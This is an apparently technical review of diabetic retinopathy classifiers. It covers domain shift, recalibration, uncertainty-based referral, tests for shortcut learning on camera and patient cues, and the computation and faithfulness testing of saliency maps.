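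In *Look at What Matters* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran 15 existing set-ups through one pipeline, training on five collections and testing on the sixth. Plain training of Swin-T, a small transformer, gave an average kappa of 0.710. Seven methods designed for DR scored between 0.708 and 0.723, with AdvBlur the lowest. GDRNet, which had beaten its rivals on average in *Towards Generalizable Diabetic Retinopathy Grading in Unseen Domains* (2023), scored 0.715. VREx, a general method not designed for eye images, scored highest of the existing methods, at 0.725.

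The new method of Zhang and colleagues, which grades a photograph only by how strongly small regions match patterns it has learned to associate with disease, reached 0.761. This gain is larger than any of the others, but it too comes from the method's own developers. They rebuilt five of the rival methods from published descriptions because no code was available, and a rebuilt method may perform worse than the original.

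They also degraded the test photographs from three collections. With plain training, kappa fell by 0.053 under blur and 0.059 at half resolution, compared with 0.004 and 0.003 with the new method. Most of this protection comes from training the network to give a damaged photograph the same grade as the clean original. Without that step, the new method's kappa fell by 0.081 and 0.082, more than with plain training. Training used the same types of damage as the test, so the result is little evidence of how the network would handle cataracts, reflections or other defects that were not in its training.

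### Recalibrating on local data

A clinic can also leave the network alone and adjust what happens to its scores. If only disease frequency has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

When a well-calibrated network is trained on data where 19% of photographs are referable, as in Kaggle EyePACS, a score of 0.5 means even odds that a photograph is referable. In a clinic like IDRiD's, where 62% are referable, the same score corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.87. The formula assumes that diseased eyes look the same in both places and that healthy eyes do too, so it can't correct for a change of camera.

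Choosing a new threshold corrects a wider range of shifts but requires graded local photographs. A clinic needs roughly 138 patients with referable DR to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). If 6.4% of its patients have referable DR, it must grade photographs from about 2,200 people to find that many.

Neither adjustment changes the order of the scores. If a clinic's network has an AUC of 0.55, moving the threshold can reduce missed disease only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

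### Refusing uncertain cases

A classifier can refer photographs whose predictions are most uncertain to a person. In 2021, Band and colleagues built a benchmark for this. They trained networks on EyePACS photographs from the United States and tested them on APTOS photographs from India, a task they called the country shift. They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty by how much the results improved as the most uncertain cases went to an expert.

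In a similar test, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) kept RETFound frozen and trained small final layers to classify its features. One layer, trained on APTOS, found 98.1% of referable cases in 366 held-back APTOS photographs and missed three. Sending the most uncertain 20% of photographs to a person removed all three misses. These results are somewhat flattering because Mardhani had picked that version for its sensitivity on the same photographs.

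On the Chinese collection DDR, the same layer missed 616 of 844 referable cases, finding only 27.0%. After it referred the most uncertain 20% of photographs, 519 misses remained among those it kept. Referring 20% at random would leave about 493. The uncertainty estimate was therefore worse than chance at finding the missed cases, because the network was often confident when it was wrong.

Lowering the threshold to 0.01 did not solve the problem either. The layer then caught 98.8% of referable cases, but it also flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 photographs without referable disease. Its AUC was 0.583 on DDR, compared with 0.971 on APTOS. Part of that fall is because the DDR photographs are harder to classify, since even layers trained on DDR reached only about 0.87. Men and colleagues reached 0.970 on DDR without training on it, by retraining the whole network on several collections with images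 more than twice as wide. The large fall therefore comes from this particular set-up and is not inevitable when a classifier is used in a different country.

Uncertainty estimates were more useful when the final layer had been trained on DDR. One such layer missed 129 referable cases. Referring the most uncertain 20% of photographs (375 of 1,878) to human readers cut that to 72, compared with about 103 if the same number had been referred at random. The layer would still wrongly flag another 194 photographs.

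## Tests for shortcut learning

To find out whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as using the camera as a cue, researchers have to test for the shortcut itself, because accuracy can fall on a new camera for other reasons. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on the Canon photographs in BRSET and tested them on the Nikon ones. Quadratic weighted kappa for DR grades fell from 0.692 to 0.527. But 18.6% of the Nikon photographs were of inadequate quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, mostly because they did not show the right part of the retina. Agreement may have fallen because more of the Nikon photographs lacked the detail needed for grading.

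### Correlated, encoded or used

A cue is a shortcut only if the network's output depends on it. This is easy to confuse with the cue being correlated with the label in the training data, or with the network's features (the numbers from which it computes its final score) containing the cue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls the presence of a cue in the features "cue encoding" and the output's dependence on it "cue reliance".

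| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The cue is correlated with the label | Count the grades separately for each camera, age group or sex. This needs no network. |
| The features contain the cue | Freeze the network and train a small classifier to predict the cue from its features. |
| The output depends on the cue | Change the cue while keeping the eye the same, or test on data where the correlation is absent or reversed. |

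Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, showed that how strongly a classifier encodes an attribute can differ greatly from how much it relies on it. They trained 125 copies of a chest X-ray classifier for fluid around the lungs, varying how easily age could be read from each copy's features. If the classifier uses age as a shortcut, copies that encode age more strongly should also have more unequal error rates across age groups. On the original data this link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the team removed X-rays so that patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than the others. When they balanced the ages, there was no significant link.

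Some copies trained on the balanced data encoded age as well as some trained on the skewed data, to within about nine years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in the copies trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on skewed data. Finding age in a network's features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

To test whether a disease classifier relies on a patient's sex, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the image regions that matter to it with those that matter to a second network trained to predict sex. They compare regions because sex cannot be edited out of an image as it could be out of text. Their baseline is a disease classifier trained on balanced data. Close agreement with the sex network suggests that the classifier may be using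 sex as a shortcut, but does not prove it, because a region can matter to both networks for different reasons. They tested the method on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, not on retinal photographs.

### Why retinal photographs invite shortcuts

Large retinal collections pool photographs from many clinics, which differ in their equipment and their patients. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (Müller, Koch and colleagues, 2024) reports that EyePACS records list 14 types of camera. It gives the example of two hospitals whose cameras produce different hues and whose patients come from different ethnic groups, so a network could predict ethnicity from hue alone. Hue can predict disease in the same way if one hospital treats sicker patients. Wei and colleagues describe how a network might grade a healthy eye as having moderate retinopathy because a new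 camera's strong colours resemble those of diseased eyes in the network's training data.

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues showed that a network can predict a person's age and sex from a fundus photograph. Age is often correlated with DR in the datasets. In Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022), *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map*, participants with referable DR were 58.4 years old on average, and the others were 48.8. A network trained on such data could learn to use signs of age in the image to predict DR.

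### A classifier that reads only the camera

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs. An eye hospital took 500 of them with camera A, and 450 of these show referable DR. Community clinics took the other 500 with camera B, and 50 of these show referable DR. A classifier that calls every camera A photograph referable and every camera B photograph healthy is right 900 times out of 1,000, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It will do equally well on new photographs from the same places.

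Now suppose each camera has taken 250 referable and 250 non-referable photographs. The classifier gets 500 of the 1,000 right, which is no better than chance. If the hospital and the clinics swap cameras, it gets only 100 right.

A real network is more likely to use both the camera and the lesions. Suppose its lesion scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in healthy and diseased eyes, that diseased eyes score two standard deviations higher on average, and that camera A adds another two standard deviations to the score of every image it takes. The table gives the AUC of both classifiers.

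| Test set | Referable, camera A | Referable, camera B | AUC, camera only | AUC, lesions and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| One camera at a time | any mix | any mix | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Without the camera's contribution, the second network would have an AUC of 0.92 on every test set. The shortcut raises its AUC to 0.98 on data like the training set, so a developer comparing versions on such data would choose the one with the shortcut.

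Measuring the AUC separately for each camera is an easy and popular check. It exposes a classifier that uses only the camera but misses the mixed case in the last row of the table, because shifting all of one camera's scores by the same amount leaves that camera's AUC unchanged. Detecting this reliance requires pooling photographs from both cameras after balancing the grades between them.

### Artefacts planted in retinal images

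Researchers can also create a false cue and see whether a network learns it. Zang and colleagues did this with a classifier for referable DR, using 456 scans of the macula that each combined an OCT image with an OCT angiography image. On the unaltered scans, the classifier had an AUC of 0.97. The team then added five rectangles to both images of every referable scan, and a classifier trained on the resulting set reached 100% accuracy.

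Zang and colleagues also trained a second network to alter a referable scan until the classifier labelled it non-referable. For the classifier trained with rectangles, the network altered only the rectangles, which suggests that the classifier had stopped using signs of disease. However, the rectangles were an unrealistically reliable cue, because they appeared in every referable scan and in no others. A camera's colour cast is never that reliable, and a network trained with a weaker cue can still reduce its errors by learning the lesions too.

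Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on fundus photographs, with a weaker cue. They added a marker to training photographs so that it correlated with moderate or worse DR. The marker was in the black corner outside the retina in one version and at a fixed place on the retina in the other. They tested the networks on two collections left out of training, with no marker, with the marker correlated as in training, and with the correlation reversed. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa for plain training and for their region-matching method.

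| Marker | Network | APTOS: none / as in training / reversed | DDR: none / as in training / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Plain | 0.815 / 0.796 / 0.604 | 0.680 / 0.802 / 0.644 |
| In the corner | Own method | 0.851 / 0.851 / 0.851 | 0.732 / 0.732 / 0.732 |
| On the retina | Plain | 0.835 / 0.818 / 0.639 | 0.681 / 0.800 / 0.633 |
| On the retina | Own method | 0.855 / 0.835 / 0.573 | 0.716 / 0.819 / 0.619 |

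With plain training, the network learned to use the marker wherever it was. On DDR, the marker raised kappa from 0.68 to 0.80, a larger gain than any method for unfamiliar cameras achieved in the same team's comparison. The plain network still agreed fairly well with the human grades when the correlation was reversed, so it must also have been using the lesions, like the mixed classifier in the two-camera example.

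Their own method ignored the corner marker only because the software excludes anything not connected to the retina. With a simpler mask based on brightness, the white marker counted as retina, and reversing the correlation lowered kappa by 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR. A marker on the retina affected this method about as much as it affected plain training, but adding one to a photograph changed the predicted grade about half the time, compared with about a quarter for the plain network. Basing a grade on small regions makes it easier to see which region mattered, but doesn't stop the network from treating an artefact as a lesion.

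### Patient attributes in handheld photographs

Fernandes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement and Assessment of Shortcuts in Ophthalmological Retinal Imaging Exams*, looked for shortcuts that had not been added deliberately. They used mBRSET, the Brazilian collection of fundus photographs from a handheld camera, and kept only good-quality images centred on the macula. They trained the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 and the transformers DINOv2 and Swin V2 to detect referable DR. They also trained the networks to predict five patient attributes. Figures below are test-set AUCs, with the number of cases in brackets.

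| Task and group | ConvNeXt V2 | DINOv2 | Swin V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting an attribute** | | | |
| Age over 50 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.879 |
| Sex | 0.766 | 0.534 | 0.768 |
| Health insurance | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.417 |
| **Detecting referable DR** | | | |
| Everyone (498) | 0.943 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| Age 50 or under (81) | 0.971 | 0.801 | 0.887 |
| Age over 50 (417) | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.914 |
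| Women (329) | 0.952 | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| Men (169) | 0.934 | 0.882 | 0.908 |
| Uninsured (455) | 0.943 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Insured (39) | 0.971 | 0.771 | 0.857 |

The networks predicted age well, education and obesity poorly, and insurance no better than chance. The photographs therefore contain information about age, but these results do not show that a network trained to detect diabetic retinopathy encodes age, let alone uses it.

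The subgroup differences are hard to interpret. DINOv2's AUC is 10 points lower in younger patients, while ConvNeXt V2's is 3 points higher. The insured group looks worst for two of the networks, but it has only 39 cases. All three of its AUCs are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only four of those cases were referable. If so, ranking one of the four last instead of first would lower the AUC by 25 points.

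Fernandes and colleagues then tried to separate medical information from patient attributes, which is called disentanglement. Their new network turns each photograph into two lists of numbers. One list has to predict DR and the other the attribute, and a decoder has to rebuild the photograph from both. During training, the program adds noise to one list, rebuilds the photograph, encodes it again and penalizes any change in the other list.

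| Network | Attribute separated | AUC for DR, before and after | Change in gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Age | 0.94 → 0.87 | Age gap fell from 4 points to 1; insurance gap rose from 3 to 21 |
| DINOv2 | Sex | 0.88 → 0.90 | Age gap fell by 8 points; insurance gap rose by 6 |
| Swin V2 | Insurance | 0.91 → 0.88 | Gaps for age, insurance and obesity rose by 5, 13 and 6 points |

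Fernandes and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt V2 may have relied on age, because it predicted age well and got worse at detecting DR once age was separated out. The Swin V2 result weakens that inference. Its AUC fell by 3 points after insurance was separated out, even though it had been unable to predict insurance, so the procedure itself can lower the AUC. The disentangled networks also differed from the originals in design and training settings. A fairer test would be to train the new design twice, with and without the penalty, and remove the same attribute from all three networks.

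### Training against a known shortcut

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to stop a network from using a known cue. They used three tasks, none of which involved fundus photographs. The first was to tell small digits from large ones, with line thickness as the cue. The second was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. The third was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, on OCT scans. The cue in this task was artificial, created by a filter that removes a narrow band of fine detail from the scan.

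In each training set, the cue matched the label in 95% of images. The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often. The other methods change the training itself. Most of them split the features into a part z₁ for the diagnosis and a part z₂ for the cue, and penalise any dependence between the two:

loss = classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

D is a measure of statistical dependence, such as distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives the AUC on the original test set and then on one where the correlation was reversed, so that the cue indicated the wrong label in 95% of images.

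| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | OCT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.79 → 0.46 | 0.99 → 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.49 | 0.99 → 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.98 |

On OCT scans, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.99 on the original test set, where no scan had been filtered, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. The 0.74 is an average over five training runs that varied widely, so how strongly the model relied on the shortcut depended partly on chance.

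Rebalancing accounted for most of the improvement on digits and chest X-rays, and is the easiest method to apply. However, it needs enough examples of the rare combinations of cue and class, and every image needs a label for the cue. Researchers can label images by camera model, but they can't label a cue that nobody has noticed.

In the digit experiment, the network largely stopped using line thickness after rebalancing, although it still encoded it. The AUC on the reversed test rose from 0.88 to 0.97, but a simple classifier could still predict line thickness from the diagnostic features with 84% accuracy, slightly more than the 80% after ordinary training.

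Weak correlations did little harm in this benchmark. On digits, the remedies did not substantially outperform ordinary training until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases. That threshold will differ for other images. A small lesion is harder to learn than the shape of a digit, which makes a model more likely to rely on an easy cue.

### Correct diagnoses without the lesion

In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate classifiers use the part of the image that contains the lesion. They used breast ultrasound, photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, but no fundus images. A vision transformer combines information from image patches into one summary vector. They found the patch whose features were most similar to this vector and checked whether that patch fell inside a box around the lesion. They compared the transformer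 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Images | Transformer: accuracy / top patch in the box | ResNet-50: accuracy / top patch in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 88.8% / 7.1% | 86.2% / 69.0% |
| Skin lesions | 83.0% / 39.3% | 86.7% / 95.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 78.9% / 4.0% | 88.4% / 41.0% |

On breast ultrasound, the transformer was slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, although the patch most similar to its summary vector was almost never on the lesion. Bai and colleagues interpret this as reliance on background shortcuts. But this similarity doesn't measure how much a patch contributed to the diagnosis. Information also passes between patches, so a patch over healthy tissue can carry information about a lesion elsewhere.

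The second piece of evidence is that the transformer's features still formed separate clusters for normal, benign and malignant cases when it was given only the background of each ultrasound image. This is closer to a real test of whether the model relies on the background, because it changes the input. But if the lesion was blanked out, the hole would still show its size and outline, and normal images would have no hole. A stronger test would fill the hole with realistic healthy tissue and check whether the diagnosis changed.

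### When age is real information

Brown and colleagues point out that many diseases are more common in one sex or age group, and that removing information about age or sex can make a classifier worse. They therefore call the use of an attribute a shortcut only if it makes the results less fair without considerably improving accuracy.

Age can help grade DR when the photograph is ambiguous. Suppose a faint spot is five times as likely in an eye with referable DR as in one without, and that referable DR affects 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. By Bayes' rule, a younger patient with the spot has a 21% chance of referable DR, and an older patient with it has a 56% chance. A classifier with a threshold of 0.3 would refer only the older patient. Using age in this way will be right more often than ignoring it, provided the clinic's patients resemble those in the training data.

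A classifier that relies on age would make more mistakes on people whose risk is unusual for their age. For example, a 25-year-old who has had type 1 diabetes since childhood may have a higher risk than the average for young patients. The classifier would be more likely to miss this patient's disease than the same disease in someone older. Age matters less when the photograph shows clearer signs of disease, because new vessels indicate proliferative retinopathy at any age.

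A classifier's use of age or camera type could be defended because both are correlated with DR, but the correlation with age lasts longer. It has a biological basis and changes slowly. Camera type is correlated with DR because photographs from an eye hospital are more likely to show disease, and that correlation disappears when the hospital buys a new camera.

Unequal accuracy between age groups can also have causes other than shortcuts. In the data for a skin classifier that Brown and colleagues tested, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The classifier encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older people, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically change the difference in accuracy between age groups.

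### Evidence from naturally occurring cues

Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of a shortcut that was not added deliberately. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a classifier on 24,000 X-rays and compared its performance on collapsed lungs with and without a drain. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Earlier work on another collection also found a gap, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77. The classifiers therefore did worse on untreated cases, where a diagnosis would be most useful. Part of the gap could be due to severity, if the cases with drains were more severe and so easier to detect.

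The evidence of shortcut learning in DR classifiers is weaker. In their marker experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed that a network trained on fundus photographs can learn a false cue, but they had added the cue themselves. Fernandes and colleagues studied natural attributes, but their results don't isolate the effect of age. Mínguez Monedero and colleagues got mixed results when they trained against the camera label, which is at most a hint that the original network used the camera as a cue.

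There is also evidence against heavy reliance on shortcuts, at least in networks trained on varied data. The network that Men and colleagues trained on several collections had high AUCs on unfamiliar ones, which would be very unlikely if it depended mainly on the cameras of its training clinics. It could still use a cue that all the collections share, such as age or laser treatment scars. None of these experiments tested a commercial DR system for reliance on such a cue, so the case that systems in clinical use rely on shortcuts rests mostly on evidence that networks can learn them.

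A clinic could get more direct evidence by photographing the same eyes with two cameras on the same day. Both photographs of an eye would show the same disease, so any consistent difference in score would come from the photograph. If the scores differ only in eyes with lesions, one camera probably shows the lesions more clearly. If healthy eyes also score higher on one camera, the classifier is responding to something other than disease. For laser scars, the equivalent test would compare treated and untreated eyes that have the same active disease.

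## How saliency maps are computed and tested against the model

Developers often use saliency maps, or heatmaps, to check whether a network relies on shortcuts. *ORViT-DR* (2026), for example, overlays heatmaps on fundus photographs to verify that a grading network responds to lesions and other relevant structures. This check works only if the map is faithful to the network. Some methods produce convincing maps even for a network with random weights, so researchers also test maps against the network itself, a test that requires no clinician.

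### Gradients

The simplest map measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Let S be the network's raw score for referable DR, before the final step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and let x_i be the value of pixel i. The gradient map is:

R_i = ∂S / ∂x_i

The software computes every R_i in one backward pass through the network. Each pixel has three colour values and therefore three derivatives. *Deep Image Mining for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Quellec, Charrière and colleagues, 2016) describes combining these into one number, such as the largest of their absolute values.

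A gradient measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, so a pixel can get a high value without being evidence of disease. Quellec and colleagues point out that a speck of dust on the lens can get a high value because a small change of colour would make it look more like a microaneurysm. Healthy tissue beside a lesion can also get a high value, because recolouring it would make the lesion look bigger.

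Pooling causes another error, in which a harmless spot gets a higher saliency value near a real lesion than it would far from one. Pooling shrinks the network's feature maps, so the spot and the lesion fall into the same cell, and the spot picks up some of the lesion's high value when the method traces values back to the pixels. Quellec and colleagues say this affects every method that works backwards through the layers.

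### Saturation and integrated gradients

If the network is linear and has no constant term, multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i, gives that pixel's exact share of the score S. But real networks saturate, meaning that once there is enough evidence of disease, more evidence barely changes the score. The gradient is then close to zero even for the pixels that produced the score.

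Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′ that stands for "no evidence", often a black image, and runs in a straight line to the photograph x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the photograph. The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

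Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is 2 · 0 = 0. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the straight path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the integrated gradient is 2 · 0.5 = 1.

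| x | f(x) | Slope at x | Gradient times input | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For this function of one input, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same attribution until the function saturates. After that, gradient times input is zero, while the integrated gradient still equals the full change in output. Integrated gradients always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

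Some saliency methods can assign 0 to both lesions in an eye that has two. Suppose the model's score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the lesions and both equal 1. Gradient times input gives each lesion 0, while integrated gradients gives each 0.5. Covering one lesion and measuring the change in score also gives 0, because the other lesion keeps the score at 1.

### How the baseline affects a dark lesion

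Microaneurysms and haemorrhages are darker than the retina around them, which makes a black baseline awkward. Suppose a network detects dark spots with the score S = b − c, where b is the brightness of the surroundings and c is the brightness of the spot. If b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the score is 0.3.

| Baseline | Value for the surroundings | Value for the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Black (b = 0, c = 0) | +0.6 | −0.3 |
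| Healthy retina (b = 0.6, c = 0.6) | 0 | +0.3 |

Both rows are correct and each adds up to 0.3, but with the black baseline the lesion seems to count against disease. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a DR network and found positive values at lesion edges and negative values inside. The baseline alone could produce that pattern for dark lesions.

The baseline may also explain why Alghamdi and colleagues saw integrated gradients for their lesion detector highlight part of the black border outside the retina. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero there and so is the integrated gradient, so the nonzero values suggest that they used a different baseline.

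### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Gradient maps look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph N times, computes a map E for each noisy copy and averages them:

R_i = (1/N) · Σ_n E_i(x + noise_n)

SmoothGrad averages explanations over noisy copies of an image, which can be risky when lesions are small. When Alghamdi and colleagues added mild sensor noise to test photographs from one collection, the mean AUC of their detector, which had not been trained on noisy images, fell to 0.539, close to chance. For a network like this, SmoothGrad would average explanations from copies in which the network can hardly detect lesions.

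Guided backpropagation makes the map sharper by changing the backward pass. At each unit, it lets a value through only if the unit was active on this photograph and the value is positive:

R(below) = R(above) if the unit's output > 0 and R(above) > 0, otherwise 0

The map looks clean because the method discards everything that would lower the score S. But the map is no longer the gradient of S, so its values don't measure how much the score would change if the photograph changed.

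### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself and divides it among the units in the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, unit i receives from each unit j above it a share proportional to its contribution, which is its output a_i times the connecting weight w_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / Σ_h a_h · w_hj) · R_j

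If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1, the two units below get 0.4 and 0.2. If the contributions were 2 and −1.9, they get 12 and −11.4. These still total 0.6, but the map now shows two large opposing values. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, used 0.05, which would reduce the two values in this example to 8 and −7.6. Their total falls to 0.4, so the map no longer accounts for the whole score.

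Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible image. A difference between two LRP maps may therefore reflect how the networks are built rather than what they compute.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, doesn't go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where a_k(i, j) is the output of unit k in cell (i, j) of a grid with Z cells. It first computes an average gradient for each unit and then adds up the units' maps with these averages as weights:

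α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S / ∂a_k(i, j)

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · a_k(i, j))

An ordinary classifier averages each unit's map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so α_k is the unit's final weight v_k divided by Z, the number of cells. Before the max step, the map's cell values therefore add up exactly to the raw score, apart from the constant c. The max step then sets cells that lowered the score to zero, so a Grad-CAM map never shows evidence against disease.

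The split is exact only down to the size of a cell. The table assumes a 45-degree photograph, five halvings of resolution and a microaneurysm 65 µm wide.

| Image width | Grid | Width of one cell on the retina | Cell area compared with the microaneurysm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 7 × 7 | 1.9 mm | 1,100 times |
| 512 pixels | 16 × 16 | 0.84 mm | 210 times |
| 1024 pixels | 32 × 32 | 0.42 mm | 53 times |

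To display the map, software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which puts the peak of an isolated bright cell at its centre. Suppose a network with 1024-pixel images detects a single microaneurysm, and Grad-CAM correctly highlights the cell that contains it. If the lesion covers 20 of the cell's 1,024 pixels and can be anywhere in the cell, the peak lands on it only about 2% of the time. A doctor would usually see a warm patch centred on healthy retina, with the lesion somewhere inside the patch. The filters in the last layer also receive input from beyond their own cell, so the lesion may lie outside a bright cell.

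Computing Grad-CAM from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it also makes the maps much less specific to each class. They also proposed guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider Grad-CAM-type maps poorly suited to showing fine evidence, such as capillary haemorrhages, which are small but can decide a diagnosis.

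### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map is faithful, removing the regions it ranks highest should lower the score quickly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for a standard measure, the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_{k=0..L} [s(x) − s(x_k)]

Here x_k is the photograph after the software has replaced its k highest-ranked regions. Suppose a photograph scores 0.90, and replacing three regions one at a time in the map's order lowers the score to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The AOPC is (0 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.43. If replacing regions in random order gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70, the AOPC is 0.09, so the map's highest-ranked regions affect the score more than average.

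Other studies plot the model's score as pixels are removed and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. They often add an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better.

The size of the deleted regions limits how precisely a deletion test can check a saliency map. Ayhan and colleagues divided 512-pixel fundus photographs into 64 patches and replaced four at a time with random noise. Each patch spans about 1.7 mm of retina, so the test can't distinguish a map that highlights a microaneurysm from one that highlights a vessel a millimetre away in the same patch. *Soft-CAM* (2025) describes a similar test for medical images with patches of 33 by 33 pixels.

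A more serious problem is that software cannot remove pixels without replacing them. Grey squares, noise and blur all produce images that no fundus camera would take, and the score may fall simply because the network has never trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

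In a retinal photograph, the replacement can also resemble disease. A dark square might affect the network like a haemorrhage, and a bright one like an exudate. Blur erases small red dots but leaves a pale glow where the exudates were. Alghamdi and colleagues found that even heavily blurred photographs kept much of the evidence for hard exudates.

The results also depend on the patch size, what replaces the removed pixels, and whether researchers track the score of the predicted class or the true class, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods do well when researchers remove the most relevant pixels first but badly when they remove the least relevant first.

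A procedure called ROAD makes the images less unnatural by filling the gaps left by removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses ROAD while removing pixels in two orders, most salient first and least salient first, and measures how much more the model's score falls with the first order. For an uninformative map the difference is zero, because both orders lower the score equally.

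### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. They replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image, then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in the same way as the test images, a fall in accuracy means that the missing pixels carried information. The researchers trained five networks for each setting, on three collections of everyday photographs, and compared each saliency method with random removal and with a simple edge filter.

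Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level of removal, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad that use the same noisy copies did far better. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

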